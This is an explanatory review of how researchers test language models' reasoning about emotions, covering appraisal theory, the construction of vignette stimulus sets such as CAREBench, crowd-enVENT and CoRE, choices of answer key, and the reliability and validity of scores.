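# Testing whether language models reason about emotions: design, validity and limits

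## What does it mean to test a language model's reasoning about emotions?

Affective reasoning means inferring what someone feels, or why, from events and that person's goals and beliefs. Psychologists have long studied it in children and adults. Researchers have recently begun to test it in language models, usually with vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a situation. After each vignette, they ask the model what the person felt, how the person judged the event, or what happened. They compare the model's answers with human answers or with the predictions of a psychological theory.

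*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) includes one such vignette about Amy, a high school student who has applied to a local state college and a private liberal arts college. Suppose the private college accepts her and the state college rejects her. How she feels depends on which college she wanted. She is probably unhappy if she wanted the state college, but has good reason to celebrate if she wanted the private one. How she takes the rejection also depends on whether she thinks she could have influenced the decision or sees admissions as mostly random.

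### Recognising, inferring and having an emotion

A reader needs little more than the meaning of "furious" to identify the emotion in "I am absolutely furious about this", an example from *AIPsy-Affect* (2026). Amy's story contains no such word, so the reader has to work out her feelings from what she wanted and believed. Gandhi and colleagues treat recognizing emotion from words, faces or voices as a perception task, in which the answer lies in the stimulus alone. Affective reasoning also requires some understanding of how goals and beliefs lead to feelings.

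In *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, Klinger (2026) trained separate classifiers on dozens of collections of labelled text, using XLM-RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Out of a perfect score of 1, the classifiers scored .97 on sentences researchers had written to express an emotion, .91 on tweets labelled by their own hashtags, and .59 on descriptions of events with the emotion words masked. These collections also differ in their labels and kinds of text, so the missing words cannot account for the whole gap.

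A text can involve several people's emotions. Klinger separates the writer's emotion from that of a person in the text and from the reader's own reaction. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) also distinguishes what an author felt during an event from what the author expressed in a social media post about it. Tests of affective reasoning usually ask about the experiencer, the person who lived through the event. A language model that takes such a test is in the position of an observer, who only reads about the event and judges what the experiencer felt.

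Recognising or inferring an emotion is different from having one. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) lists five components of an emotional episode: an evaluation of the situation, a readiness to act, bodily changes, outward behaviour, and feeling. One can answer a question about Amy correctly without undergoing any of these.

Other research looks for emotion-like states in the models themselves. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they artificially strengthened some of these representations, the model's behaviour changed. They call this "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply subjective experience. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg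 and Gross (2026) think even this term is too strong. They see in Claude a learned representation of the concept of fear, but not the reorganisation of processing that fear causes in people, where it narrows attention and speeds up decisions. Vignette scores cannot settle this dispute, because a model could reason well about Amy's disappointment whether or not it has emotions of its own.

### From event to appraisal to emotion

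Most of these tests draw on appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories that took its modern form in the 1960s. According to these theories, a person evaluates, or appraises, an event against what she cares about, often automatically. This appraisal then shapes her feelings, her bodily response and what she is inclined to do. Moors and colleagues add that the process loops, because a change in her body or behaviour can alter how she sees the event.

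Theorists disagree about the full list of appraisal dimensions, the scales on which people evaluate events, but most lists include these five:

- Goal relevance: does the decision matter to Amy at all? If she has already decided to take a job instead, neither letter will affect her much.
- Goal congruence: is the outcome the one she wanted?
- Certainty: is the rejection final, or might a place still open up?
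- Responsibility, also called agency: who or what caused it? If Amy blames her own careless application she may feel regret, and if she blames a teacher who forgot to send a reference, anger.
- Control, also called coping potential: can she do anything about it?

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a test based on people's accounts of events in their own lives, uses the same five under slightly different names and divides them into 22 rating questions.

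Two dimensions with two values each are enough to get four emotions out of one event. Gandhi and colleagues assigned an emotion to each combination of goal congruence and control. For the news that the private college has accepted Amy and the state college has rejected her, their assignments come out as follows:

| College Amy wanted | Her view of admissions | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Private | She could influence the decision | Joyful |
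| Private | Mostly random | Grateful |
| State | She could influence the decision | Frustrated |
| State | Mostly random | Disappointed |

Goal congruence largely distinguishes positive emotions from negative ones, but telling the negative emotions apart requires more information. *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task* distinguishes two kinds of control, which are whether human action could change the outcome and whether this particular person has the power to change it. Sadness goes with low values on both, and anger with high values on both. Fear arises when people could control the outcome but this person lacks the power to do so. A test question about how much "control" Amy had could refer to either kind, so two careful readers might answer it differently.

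Appraisal theorists expect the same event to produce different emotions in different people, but the same appraisals to generally produce the same emotion. In the data, appraisals and emotions are less closely linked than the table suggests. Yeo and Ong (2024), in *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions*, pooled 309 studies covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. Three quarters of the predicted links were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33. At that strength, a single appraisal accounts for about a tenth of the variation in an emotion. Psychologists also dispute whether these links describe how emotions arise or how people believe they arise.

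### Inference forwards and backwards

An observer can reason from the event to the emotion or start from the emotion and work back. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, express the possibilities as conditional probabilities. Let *o* stand for the outcome, *b* and *d* for the person's beliefs and desires, and *e* for the emotion. Forward inference estimates P(*e* | *o*, *b*, *d*), the probability of an emotion given what happened and what the person believed and wanted. Backward inference can aim at the event, P(*o* | *e*, *b*, *d*), or at the mental states, P(*b*, *d* | *e*, *o*). Bayes' rule connects the directions. For the event it gives:

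P(*o* | *e*, *b*, *d*) ∝ P(*e* | *o*, *b*, *d*) × P(*o* | *b*, *d*)

A rejection from the state college is a good explanation of Amy's disappointment if it would disappoint someone with her wishes and was reasonably likely to begin with. A friend who knows which college she wanted can infer the rejection from her disappointment. Another friend, who knows the result but not her wishes, can use the same disappointment to infer which college she wanted.

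Ong and colleagues list several other kinds of inference. An observer may have to combine conflicting cues, as when someone smiles after losing a wallet. Observers also predict what an angry person will do next, or judge how someone would have felt if the event had not happened.

People find some of these inferences harder than others. Gandhi and colleagues collected about 20 human answers to each of their questions and measured how often one person's choice matched the majority choice of the others. For stories built like Amy's, the rate was 64% for the emotion, 92% for the outcome, 86% for the person's goal and 73% for whether the person felt in control. The emotion question had four options and the others had two, so guessing would give 25% and 50%. On a scale where guessing is 0 and full agreement is 100, the rates are 52, 83, 72 and 46, in the same order.

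People agree least about control, and the table of Amy's emotions suggests why. An observer who knows her goal can infer the outcome just by telling good feelings from bad, but has to distinguish frustration from disappointment, or joy from gratitude, to infer whether she felt in control. A model could therefore infer outcomes very well with only a coarse grasp of emotion.

Inferring what caused an emotion is even harder from a face alone. In *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) showed 93 people 88 silent clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot. Each clip showed one contestant reacting to the result, and viewers had to pick which of the four possible results had occurred. They were right 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

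Viewers made systematic mistakes. When both contestants had chosen to steal and so won nothing, viewers mostly thought the two had split the money. A statistical model closely reproduced the pattern of answers by combining the emotions people saw in the faces with the emotions they expected after each result. A model that used only the emotions people saw in the faces did much worse. Houlihan and colleagues take this as evidence that people reason about emotions even when they seem to be simply recognizing them in a face.

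### What a score takes for granted

Suppose a language model gives the expected answer on 80% of several hundred vignettes. To conclude that it can reason about emotions, a researcher has to assume that the vignettes evoke the intended emotions, that the answer key is right, that the scoring is fair, and that answering correctly requires reasoning about emotions.

Vignettes leave out details, and readers fill them in differently. Ong and colleagues note that an observer may consider different features of an event than the experiencer did, or may be wrong about what the experiencer knew. For example, someone who thinks Sally had already seen her glowing performance review will not expect it to surprise her. The question may also be unclear. Bagdon and colleagues asked people to rate how sudden events were, and wonder how anyone should rate the suddenness of reading a news article about a bombing.

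The answer key, or ground truth, may come from theory, from the people who have the emotion or from observers, and these sources can conflict. Gandhi and colleagues wrote a second group of stories that varied whether an outcome was safe and whether the person expected it. On the emotion questions, participants agreed with one another 69% of the time but with the theory's label only 41% of the time. If the theory had been the answer key, a model that answered just as people do would have failed most of these items. The researchers instead scored the models against the majority human answer.

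Whether the scoring is fair depends partly on the statistic. Four are common in this field:

- A correlation shows how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step).
- Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce, so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance.
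- F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model found, and is low if either is low.
- Root mean square error gives the typical distance between predicted and actual ratings, counting large misses more heavily than small ones.

The choice between correlation and error as a measure can change the verdict. If a model rates every event exactly two points higher than people do, its correlation with the human ratings is perfect, but its root mean square error is 2. An error figure also means little without a baseline. In the study by Bagdon and colleagues, readers who estimated how authors had appraised events did about as well as someone who gives the average rating every time.

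Even the averaging method can change whether a model or human observers score higher. Sun and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human observers at naming the positive emotions that experiencers had reported. The model scored well below the observers (.490 against .615) when F1 was calculated for each story and then averaged, but slightly above them (.535 against .525) when all the labels were pooled first.

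Ratings and labels also measure different things. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that two raters can agree about how pleasant an experience was and still choose different words for it. It also cautions that a model may keep to a numerical scale without using it the way people do.

The last assumption, that a model needs the named ability to succeed, is the hardest to check. Most people feel bad when a college rejects them, so a model that merely associates rejection with sadness will often be right about applicants who wanted the place. Sun and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts. Llama 3.1 8B and PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, were reasonably good at labelling negative emotions. But their answers shifted less reliably than those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers replaced the experiencer's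 account of her appraisal with an observer's contrary one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that a model with the ability can also score low because of strict answer formats and complicated instructions.

### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists say a test can lack reliability or construct validity. Reliability is how consistent its results are across repeated measurements and different raters. Construct validity is how well its scores reflect the ability it is claimed to measure.

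Researchers often estimate the reliability of human raters by comparing each person with the rest. In the *Golden Balls* study, one viewer's judgments of the contestants' emotions typically correlated at .66 with the average of the other viewers' judgments. For a language model, reliability also includes whether an answer stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded, or when the options are reordered. Bagdon and colleagues prompted their model three times for every post and shuffled the lists of emotions and appraisals.

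Raters can agree and still be wrong. The viewers who judged emotions were fairly consistent with one another, but a separate group, asked what had happened, identified only 16% of the games in which both contestants had tried to steal, well below the rate expected from guessing. Houlihan and colleagues found that greater confidence went with worse performance on these clips.

Construct validity is harder to establish because nobody can directly observe an ability such as affective reasoning. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon and support a claim about it. They reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical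 tests when comparing results.

One standard form of such evidence is that scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and not with scores on tests of something else. For vignettes like Amy's, researchers would check whether models that do well on them also do well on differently built tests of affective reasoning, and whether general reading comprehension scores predict the models' ranking just as well.

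## How are the test situations written?

A language model wrote Amy's story by filling in a template. Other researchers write stories by hand to evoke a chosen emotion, ask people to describe events from their own lives, or have a model generate more stories from a small set of human examples. The method affects which events appear in the stimulus set (all the vignettes and questions in a test), how much a reader learns about the person, and whether there is a real person who could report what they felt.

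### Events people remember

Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, built crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,600 recalled events. They gave each participant an emotion and asked them to complete a sentence such as "I felt anger when/because…" with a real event. The twelve emotions were anger, boredom, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, pride, relief, sadness, shame, surprise and trust. Another version of the form asked for an event that had aroused no particular emotion. The 2,379 writers, all native English speakers, wrote about 20 words per event, then rated their own events on 21 appraisal dimensions from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

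In a second phase, five other people read each of 1,200 of these texts, guessed the writer's emotion and tried to reconstruct the writer's appraisal ratings. The opening words revealed the emotion, so Troiano and colleagues replaced emotion words with three dots, as in "I felt… when I passed the exam".

Sun and colleagues wanted longer accounts for CAREBench, so they had a chatbot based on GPT-4o interview each participant about a recent event that had mattered to them emotionally. The chatbot asked what had happened, what the person had wanted, how the situation had left them feeling, and whether anything else was important. It then assembled the answers into a story, using the participant's own words as far as possible, and the participant corrected the result. The 1,000 stories average 95 tokens (words or pieces of words).

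Each participant then answered five open questions, such as "Did you feel like you were in control? Why?", with one question for each core appraisal dimension. They also rated 22 statements about the situation, reported how positive and how negative they had felt, and chose any number of emotions from 20 groups of related words. For 500 of the stories, five observers each went through the same steps. They saw the story but none of the writer's other answers.

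This detail is expensive to collect. Sun and colleagues spent about £9,000, including pilot studies, on 1,000 first-person accounts and 2,500 observers' accounts. Troiano and colleagues paid £4,825 for their 6,600 short texts and £2,188 for 6,000 readers' judgments. To guard against participants using AI to write their memories, Sun and colleagues flagged pasted text and unusual typing speeds.

The events people recall are not a representative sample of their lives. When Troiano and colleagues asked for sad events, many people wrote about loss or illness, and when they asked for joyful ones, people wrote about births and passing exams. After three rounds, they asked some participants for an experience that other people were unlikely to have had, and gave other participants a list of topics to avoid. The list produced more variety, so they kept using it and added to it. By the end, people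 writing about fear were told to avoid walking home alone, accidents and boarding a plane. Because the list excluded the most common events, the collection no longer shows what people would most naturally report.

Recalled events also tend to be intense. On a five-point scale, the writers' average intensity was 4.0 or higher for every emotion except boredom. Many of the events that had aroused no emotion were also dramatic. In CAREBench, 771 of the 1,000 stories involved negative emotions and 456 involved positive ones; some had both.

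This selection also narrows the range of appraisals. In a pilot, Troiano and colleagues asked writers how certain they had been about what was going on during the event. The answers hardly varied, probably because people choose events they understood, and the researchers dropped the question. Most writers in CAREBench rated their event as highly relevant to them. Such stories offer little chance to test whether a model notices that an event does not matter to someone.

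Writers also know much more about their events than they write down. *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) describes this problem. Its annotators added appraisals to 1,001 existing short event descriptions without access to the experiencers' private states.

In crowd-enVENT, passing an exam was a forbidden topic for joy, pride, relief and surprise. Without the emotion word, "when I passed the exam" gives a reader almost no way to tell which of the four the writer felt. A wrong answer to such an item may come from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

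Longer stories reduce this problem but can contain invented details. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot may have added details to the memories participants described. Participants may also invent things. Troiano and colleagues asked writers whether they had really experienced the event, but could not check their answers.

### Stories written to evoke one emotion

Researchers who write the stories themselves can decide what goes into them. Skerry and Saxe needed this control for *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (2015), which compared brain activity across emotions. They prepared 200 stories, ten for each of 20 emotions, and 22 people read them in a scanner. In one story, an airline loses Caitlin's luggage, including the camping gear she needs for her trip, and refuses to compensate her after she has waited two nights at the airport.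 In another, Naomi has been struggling to keep up at work when her company announces massive payroll cuts. The next day, her boss asks her to come into his office and close the door.

Tak and Gratch (2024) later gave the same stories to GPT-4 in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*. They report that the stories are two or three sentences long, average about 51 words, and never mention the character's reaction. Skerry and Saxe also chose the characters' names at random, in case a particular name influenced readers.

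To check the stories, Skerry and Saxe asked a separate group of people which of the 20 emotions best described how each character felt. These participants chose the intended emotion 65% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, though accuracy varied between emotions. The researchers also measured reading ease, sentence complexity and word frequencies, to see whether these could explain the patterns of brain activity.

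According to Tak and Gratch, Skerry and Saxe validated their stories and labels iteratively, using participants' responses. This makes the intended emotions clearer, but it also favours stories on which people agree. People are likely to agree more about these stories than about everyday events, and the stories may be easier for a model for the same reason.

Tak and Gratch call these crafted situations stereotypical and contrast them with the idiosyncratic situations people remember. GPT-4 was more accurate on the crafted stories than on people's accounts of their own lives. But observers provided the reference answers for the crafted stories, while the people who lived through the remembered events provided the answers for those. Tak and Gratch recognised that this difference in perspective might also explain the result.

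The characters in crafted stories, such as Caitlin, do not exist, so nobody can report what they felt. Researchers have to rely instead on the writer's intention or on readers' judgments.

### One story in eight versions

Stories written separately for each emotion also differ in many other ways. For example, Caitlin is at an airport in one story and Naomi is in an office in another, and a model might use such details as clues. One remedy is to write matched pairs of vignettes, which have similar wording, setting and length and differ only in the feature being tested. Gandhi and colleagues extended this idea to families of vignettes.

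Their template for Amy's story has four factors: her goal, her sense of control, the outcome and her emotion. They had a language model write a background sentence and two alternatives for each of the first three factors:

- **Goal:** Amy wants to go to the state college, or she wants to go to the private one.
- **Control:** she thinks she can influence the decision, or she thinks admissions are mostly random.
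- **Outcome:** the state college accepts her and the private one rejects her, or the reverse.

Three factors with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios. With both outcomes included, the emotion labels from the earlier table extend to all eight:

| College Amy wants | College that accepts her | Her view of admissions | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | State | She can influence the decision | Joyful |
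| State | State | Mostly random | Grateful |
| State | Private | She can influence the decision | Frustrated |
| State | Private | Mostly random | Disappointed |
| Private | State | She can influence the decision | Frustrated |
| Private | State | Mostly random | Disappointed |
| Private | Private | She can influence the decision | Joyful |
| Private | Private | Mostly random | Grateful |

Every version contains one acceptance and one rejection, and each outcome occurs once with each of the four emotions. A model that associates "rejected" with sadness, or one college with success, would therefore predict the labels in the table no better than chance. Amy's view of admissions narrows the choice to two emotions, but a model needs both her goal and the outcome to choose between them.

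Each scenario yields four questions. The researchers hide one factor, state the other three and ask for the missing one. For the scenario in the first row, the questions work like this:

- **Emotion:** Amy wanted the state college, thought she could influence the decision, and got in. Is she joyful, grateful, frustrated or disappointed?
- **Outcome:** Amy wanted the state college, thought she could influence the decision, and is joyful. Which college accepted her?
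- **Goal:** the state college accepted Amy, she thought she could influence the decision, and she is joyful. Which college did she want?
- **Control:** Amy wanted the state college, got in, and is joyful. Did she think she could influence the decision?

Each story has eight scenarios with four questions each, which gives 32 items. Gandhi and colleagues made ten stories of this kind and ten about safety and expectation, which work the same way with the emotions relieved, surprised, resigned and devastated. The 20 stories give 640 items. They also made a second version of each item with a computer-generated face showing the character's expression, which brings the total to 1,280.

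The total of 1,280 items can make the test seem broader than it is. The items are not independent evidence, because a model that misunderstands the background to one story may fail many of that story's 64 items. Gandhi and colleagues note the small number of stories and appraisals.

The template also states things that people often leave unsaid. Before the question about Amy's emotion, the text says what she wants and how much influence she thinks she has, so the model has to combine these appraisals but not infer them from her behaviour or circumstances. The order of events can matter too. Skerry and Saxe compare someone who eats a whole cake and then swears to keep to a diet with someone who swears first and then eats the cake. A template that only switches appraisals on and off cannot capture that difference.

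Gandhi and colleagues point out that the language model writing the test items only fills in goals, beliefs and outcomes, and does not have to infer anyone's emotion. This keeps its judgments about emotion out of the answer key. But its style and its choice of familiar situations still enter the stories, and could make them easier for similar models. Researchers could check this by having people write stories for the same template and comparing models' scores on the two sets.

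Sun and colleagues object that these synthetic stories allow only one emotion each. In CAREBench, writers who reported negative emotions chose an average of 3.4 of the ten negative groups. But a template can produce new stories on demand, including ones that no model has seen in training.

### Human examples expanded by a model

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) presents CoRE, a set of situations that combines human examples with model-written ones. CoRE avoids recalled events partly because each person usually rates only their own memory. If two people then rate guilt differently, the data cannot show whether the difference comes from the events or the people. CoRE therefore has several people rate the same situations.

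The researchers built the set in four stages:

1. They took examples that participants had given in a 1985 study by the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth, and used them to create about five scenarios for each of 15 emotions.
2. They used GPT-4o to expand the set to 308 scenarios.
3. They had eight students of computing and information science check the scenarios, two students to each. Both students accepted 272, one accepted another 28, and both rejected 8. The students also wrote replacements, and 22 of these joined the 272, making 294.
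4. Two members of the research team checked and edited each remaining scenario, looking for ambiguity and for references to a particular culture or group. They kept 270.

Each scenario comes with 17 questions from the 1985 study, one for each appraisal dimension. The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States to answer them and kept the data from 41 after quality checks. This left an average of 3.7 ratings per question for each scenario.

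Two students checked the CoRE scenarios, and both accepted 88% of them. The students saw the intended emotion and only had to say whether the scenario fitted it. Skerry and Saxe's participants, who sorted stories with 65% accuracy, had the harder task of picking the emotion from 20 options. The higher figure therefore does not show that the CoRE scenarios are clearer than those stories.

Human checking can remove unrealistic or confusing scenarios, but it does not add situations that GPT-4o never proposed. OpenAI, which made GPT-4o, also made two of the eight models later tested on CoRE, o4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers also looked for general, unambiguous situations, which removed some of the personal detail that makes people react differently to the same event. That suits their aim of comparing typical emotions, but makes CoRE less useful for testing whether a model can understand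 a particular person.

### Naming the emotion and choosing the point of view

The five sets also differ in how they address the reader and in whether they reveal the emotion:

| Set | Point of view | Is the emotion named? |
|---|---|---|
| crowd-enVENT | "I" | Hidden from readers |
| CAREBench | "I" | Possibly, since writers said how the event left them feeling |
| Skerry and Saxe's stories | A named character | No |
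| Gandhi and colleagues' template | A named character | Yes, unless the question asks for it |
| CoRE | "You" | Yes |

A CoRE item begins "Imagine that you recently…" and ends by stating what "you" felt, so the reader has to infer only the appraisals that go with that emotion in that situation. Stating the emotion helps researchers compare appraisals of guilt, for example, because every reader starts from the same emotion. It would make the item unsuitable for testing whether a model can recognise that the situation causes guilt. Even when the question is about appraisals, a model might answer from general associations with guilt and make little use of the event described.

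Human annotators may also use the emotion to fill gaps in a short text. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) describes a test of this in which annotators judged seven appraisal dimensions for short event descriptions, with the emotion either hidden or shown. The hypothesis was that knowing the emotion would make their judgments more reliable.

CoRE also tested all eight of its models with the emotion removed from the prompts: o4-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Phi 4, Muse Glimmer, QwQ and DeepSeek R1. The models' ratings then varied more within each emotion and differed less between emotions. Another language model sorted their free-form answers into the 15 emotions, and on average 47% did not match the intended one. Some of these answers may have matched a similar emotion instead, since the list includes close pairs such as guilt and shame. The human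 raters always saw the emotion, so there is no human mismatch rate to show how much of the models' mismatch comes from ambiguous scenarios.

The point of view can also affect answers. When the researchers asked the same models about another person instead of "you", the models rated the same negative scenarios as less unpleasant and less effortful, and separated the emotions more sharply. The human participants answered only the "you" version, so it is unclear whether people would shift in the same way. If a study asks people about themselves and models about someone else, the wording alone could produce a difference between their answers.

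The readers of crowd-enVENT and CAREBench had to put themselves in the place of a writer who said "I", but they remained observers. A question about a named character or the writer tests reasoning about other people more directly than a question about "you", which requires the model to imagine its own reaction.

Whether rating items are phrased as questions or statements may matter. Troiano and colleagues turned standard appraisal questions into statements, such as "The event was sudden or abrupt", because they were concerned that questions might encourage people to construct a theory about their own behaviour in retrospect.

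### A checklist for designing a stimulus set

- **Match the source to the claim.** Use recalled events to test whether a model can infer what real people felt. Use matched versions of one story to test whether its answer depends on a particular goal or belief.
- **Decide what the reader must infer.** For each question, list the facts the text gives and the one it leaves out. Check that the remaining facts are enough to answer it.
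- **Look at the range of situations.** Count the topics for each emotion, and check that the set includes mild events and both high and low values on each appraisal dimension.
- **Let people name the emotion unprompted.** Do this before showing them the intended label. Report how many items you removed because people disagreed, and consider keeping those items as a separate group.
- **Give people and models the same wording.** Keep the point of view, the answer options and any mention of the emotion identical, unless one of these is what you are testing.
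- **Separate the writer from the test-taker.** If a model helps write the items, say which one, test models from other developers too, and include human-written items for comparison.
- **Count stories as well as items.** When estimating uncertainty, treat versions of the same story as related, and add new stories before adding more versions of old ones.

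## Whose answer counts as correct?

One CAREBench participant wrote about the death of a friend's mother, who was 96 and had been in hospice care. When the researchers asked how the situation had helped or hurt, the participant said it had done neither. An observer who had read the story said it had hurt, because someone the participant knew had died. The observer is wrong if experiencers supply the ground truth, but if observers supply it, the participant can be wrong about their own reaction. Researchers can't use appraisal theory to settle the disagreement without first deciding whether the death went against anything the participant wanted.

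### The theory's prediction

A theory can label every item before anyone collects a human answer. The labels are cheap and consistent, and they do not depend on who happened to take part. They also help researchers plan a balanced set, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their template. For the stories about safety and expectation, they assigned these emotions:

| Is the outcome safe? | Did the person expect it? | Emotion |
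|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Relieved |
| Yes | No | Surprised |
| No | Yes | Resigned |
| No | No | Devastated |

On the emotion questions, participants agreed with these labels far less often than with one another (41% against 69%).

The labels suggest how this can happen. If a climber was sure her rope would hold, she has little reason to feel relieved when it does, yet "relieved" is the theory's answer. If she expected it to snap, she is probably relieved as well as surprised when it holds, but only "surprised" counts as correct. "Devastated" depends more on how much a person has lost than on whether they expected it, so an expected disaster can be devastating too. Each of these emotion questions offers all four words, so a reader can easily choose a sensible answer from the wrong row.

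Gandhi and colleagues point out that people hold varied intuitive theories of emotion, which psychological theory may not capture. But this variety cannot fully explain why participants' answers differed from the labels, because the participants mostly agreed with one another. Some stories may also have failed to convey the intended appraisal, for instance by describing an outcome that readers did not consider safe.

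The researchers scored the models against the majority human answer, which fixes the problem for the emotion questions. But the other three kinds of question still use the theory's labels, because they state the emotion as a fact. For example, a reader might be told that the climber is relieved and asked whether she expected the rope to hold. "No" is a reasonable answer, but the template is designed for "yes". Researchers could avoid this by testing the labels on people first and replacing any that people reject.

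An answer key based on a theory of emotion is the natural choice for testing whether a model follows that theory, but it is a weak basis for judging whether the model understands people unless people have confirmed the labels.

### The experiencer's report

The person who had the emotion knows things nobody else does, including what they wanted and what they noticed at the time. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) calls that person's own ratings the most accurate way to label appraisals. Using these ratings as the correct answers suits any system that has to respond to an individual. Tak and Gratch give the example of a model for personal therapy, which has to track what that person really feels.

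A writer's report can still be wrong, partly because memories can be. Writers for crowd-enVENT could choose events from any point in their lives. Troiano and colleagues wanted to know how writers had judged an event as it happened, for example while they were sitting an exam, but a writer who has since learned the result may find it hard to set aside. The researchers asked writers how confident they were that their memories were accurate, but people can be confident in false memories.

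Timing may matter even over short periods. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared two collections of recorded speech in which both speakers and observers had rated the speakers' emotions. Speakers in MuSE rated themselves straight after talking, while those in IEMOCAP did so after watching their own recordings.

The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 only if two sets of ratings are identical. For valence (how negative or positive the speaker felt), agreement between speakers and observers was .78 in IEMOCAP and .30 in MuSE. For activation (how calm or excited the speaker felt), it was .56 in IEMOCAP and −.04 in MuSE.

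El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the reports probably explains the difference. People who watch themselves on video have much the same evidence as an observer, so their reports may be closer to an observer's. But the IEMOCAP speakers were also acting, and they rated clips of about four seconds, while the MuSE speakers gave one rating for about two minutes of natural speech. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show whether the difference comes from timing, acting or the length of speech rated.

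Mixed feelings cause a different kind of error. In crowd-enVENT, the "correct" emotion is the one the researchers asked the writer to describe. A writer asked about guilt may have felt just as ashamed, but a reader who answers "shame" is marked wrong. Troiano and colleagues knew that crowdworkers struggle to tell guilt from shame, and collected half as many events for each as for the other emotions.

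CAREBench lets people choose several emotions, but only from a list. Sun and colleagues grouped related words, such as "angry, frustrated, annoyed", because people name similar feelings differently. The groups prevent some false disagreements but hide the distinction between anger and frustration that some appraisal tests depend on. "Surprised" appears only among the negative emotions, alongside "confused", which leaves no obvious place for a pleasant surprise.

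People may also label their own writing carelessly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked social media users to label the emotions in their own posts, and many marked posts with clear emotional cues as "neutral". Some of these users may have been inattentive, and others may have used emotional language without feeling much. The researchers kept even the labels they found suspicious, because nobody else can verify what a writer felt.

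Errors like these limit how well any reader can score. If an experiencer would answer differently next month, no model can match both answers. Researchers could estimate this limit by asking some experiencers twice, although people who misremember may give the same wrong answer both times.

### The observers' majority

Several observers can judge any given text, including stories about fictional people. Their majority answer is a good answer key for how a situation comes across to others. Tak and Gratch suggest that a storytelling model should aim for this kind of general social perception. They add that observers' judgments are more standardised than self-reports and raise fewer privacy concerns, but can also reflect social biases and hide differences between people.

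Like the *Golden Balls* viewers, observers can agree with one another and still be wrong. Troiano and colleagues describe an experiment that the psychologist Paul Ekman reported in 1972, in which Japanese and American observers judged emotions from facial expressions. Agreement within the two groups was .79 and .86. When Ekman compared their judgments with what the people in the pictures had actually felt, accuracy was only .57 and .62, where guessing would have given .50.

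How much observers agree also depends on the question they are asked. The annotators of *EmoBank* (2022), a large collection of texts with emotion ratings, agreed more and gave more emotional ratings when they took the reader's perspective than when they took the writer's. A researcher who wants a reliable answer key might therefore choose the reader's perspective and fail to measure the writer's emotion.

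Some tests ask what a person in a scene feels but score the answer against what observers think that person feels. In an item from *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), a newcomer to a big city tries hard to fit in at work. Colleagues discussing a weekend gathering stop talking when the newcomer approaches. The model has to choose which of 62 categories best matches the newcomer's "internal experience", and only "loneliness" is correct. Experts supplied that label and a group of annotators confirmed it, but someone in this position might feel hurt or embarrassed instead. The item measures whether a model reads the scene as the annotators do, which is reasonable to test but should be described that way.

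### GPT-4 between authors and readers

Tak and Gratch compared the two human keys directly in 2024. They had GPT-4 rate the same 21 appraisals as the authors and the five readers for 1,200 crowd-enVENT events. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the sources, treating the average of the five readers as a single rater. Here are five of the appraisals, with the mean of all 21 in the last row:

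| Appraisal | Author and average reader | Author and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 | Among the five readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | .813 | .803 | .911 | .743 |
| Own responsibility | .684 | .655 | .784 | .583 |
| Own control | .481 | .425 | .575 | .419 |
| Anticipating the consequences | .295 | .158 | .352 | .227 |
| Accepting the consequences | .116 | .118 | .081 | .092 |
| Mean of all 21 | .50 | .46 | .63 | .43 |

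GPT-4 was closer to the average reader than to the author on 20 of the 21 appraisals. Its emotion labels were also closer to the readers' majority choice than to the authors' labels. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 had essentially learned the viewpoint of a general observer.

The comparison is slightly uneven because it uses the average of five readers but only one author. Averaging cancels some individual quirks, so GPT-4 might have matched the readers' average better even if it didn't lean towards observers. The readers' average agreed better with the author (.50) than the readers did with one another (.43), which shows how much steadier an average is. A fairer test would compare GPT-4 with one reader at a time.

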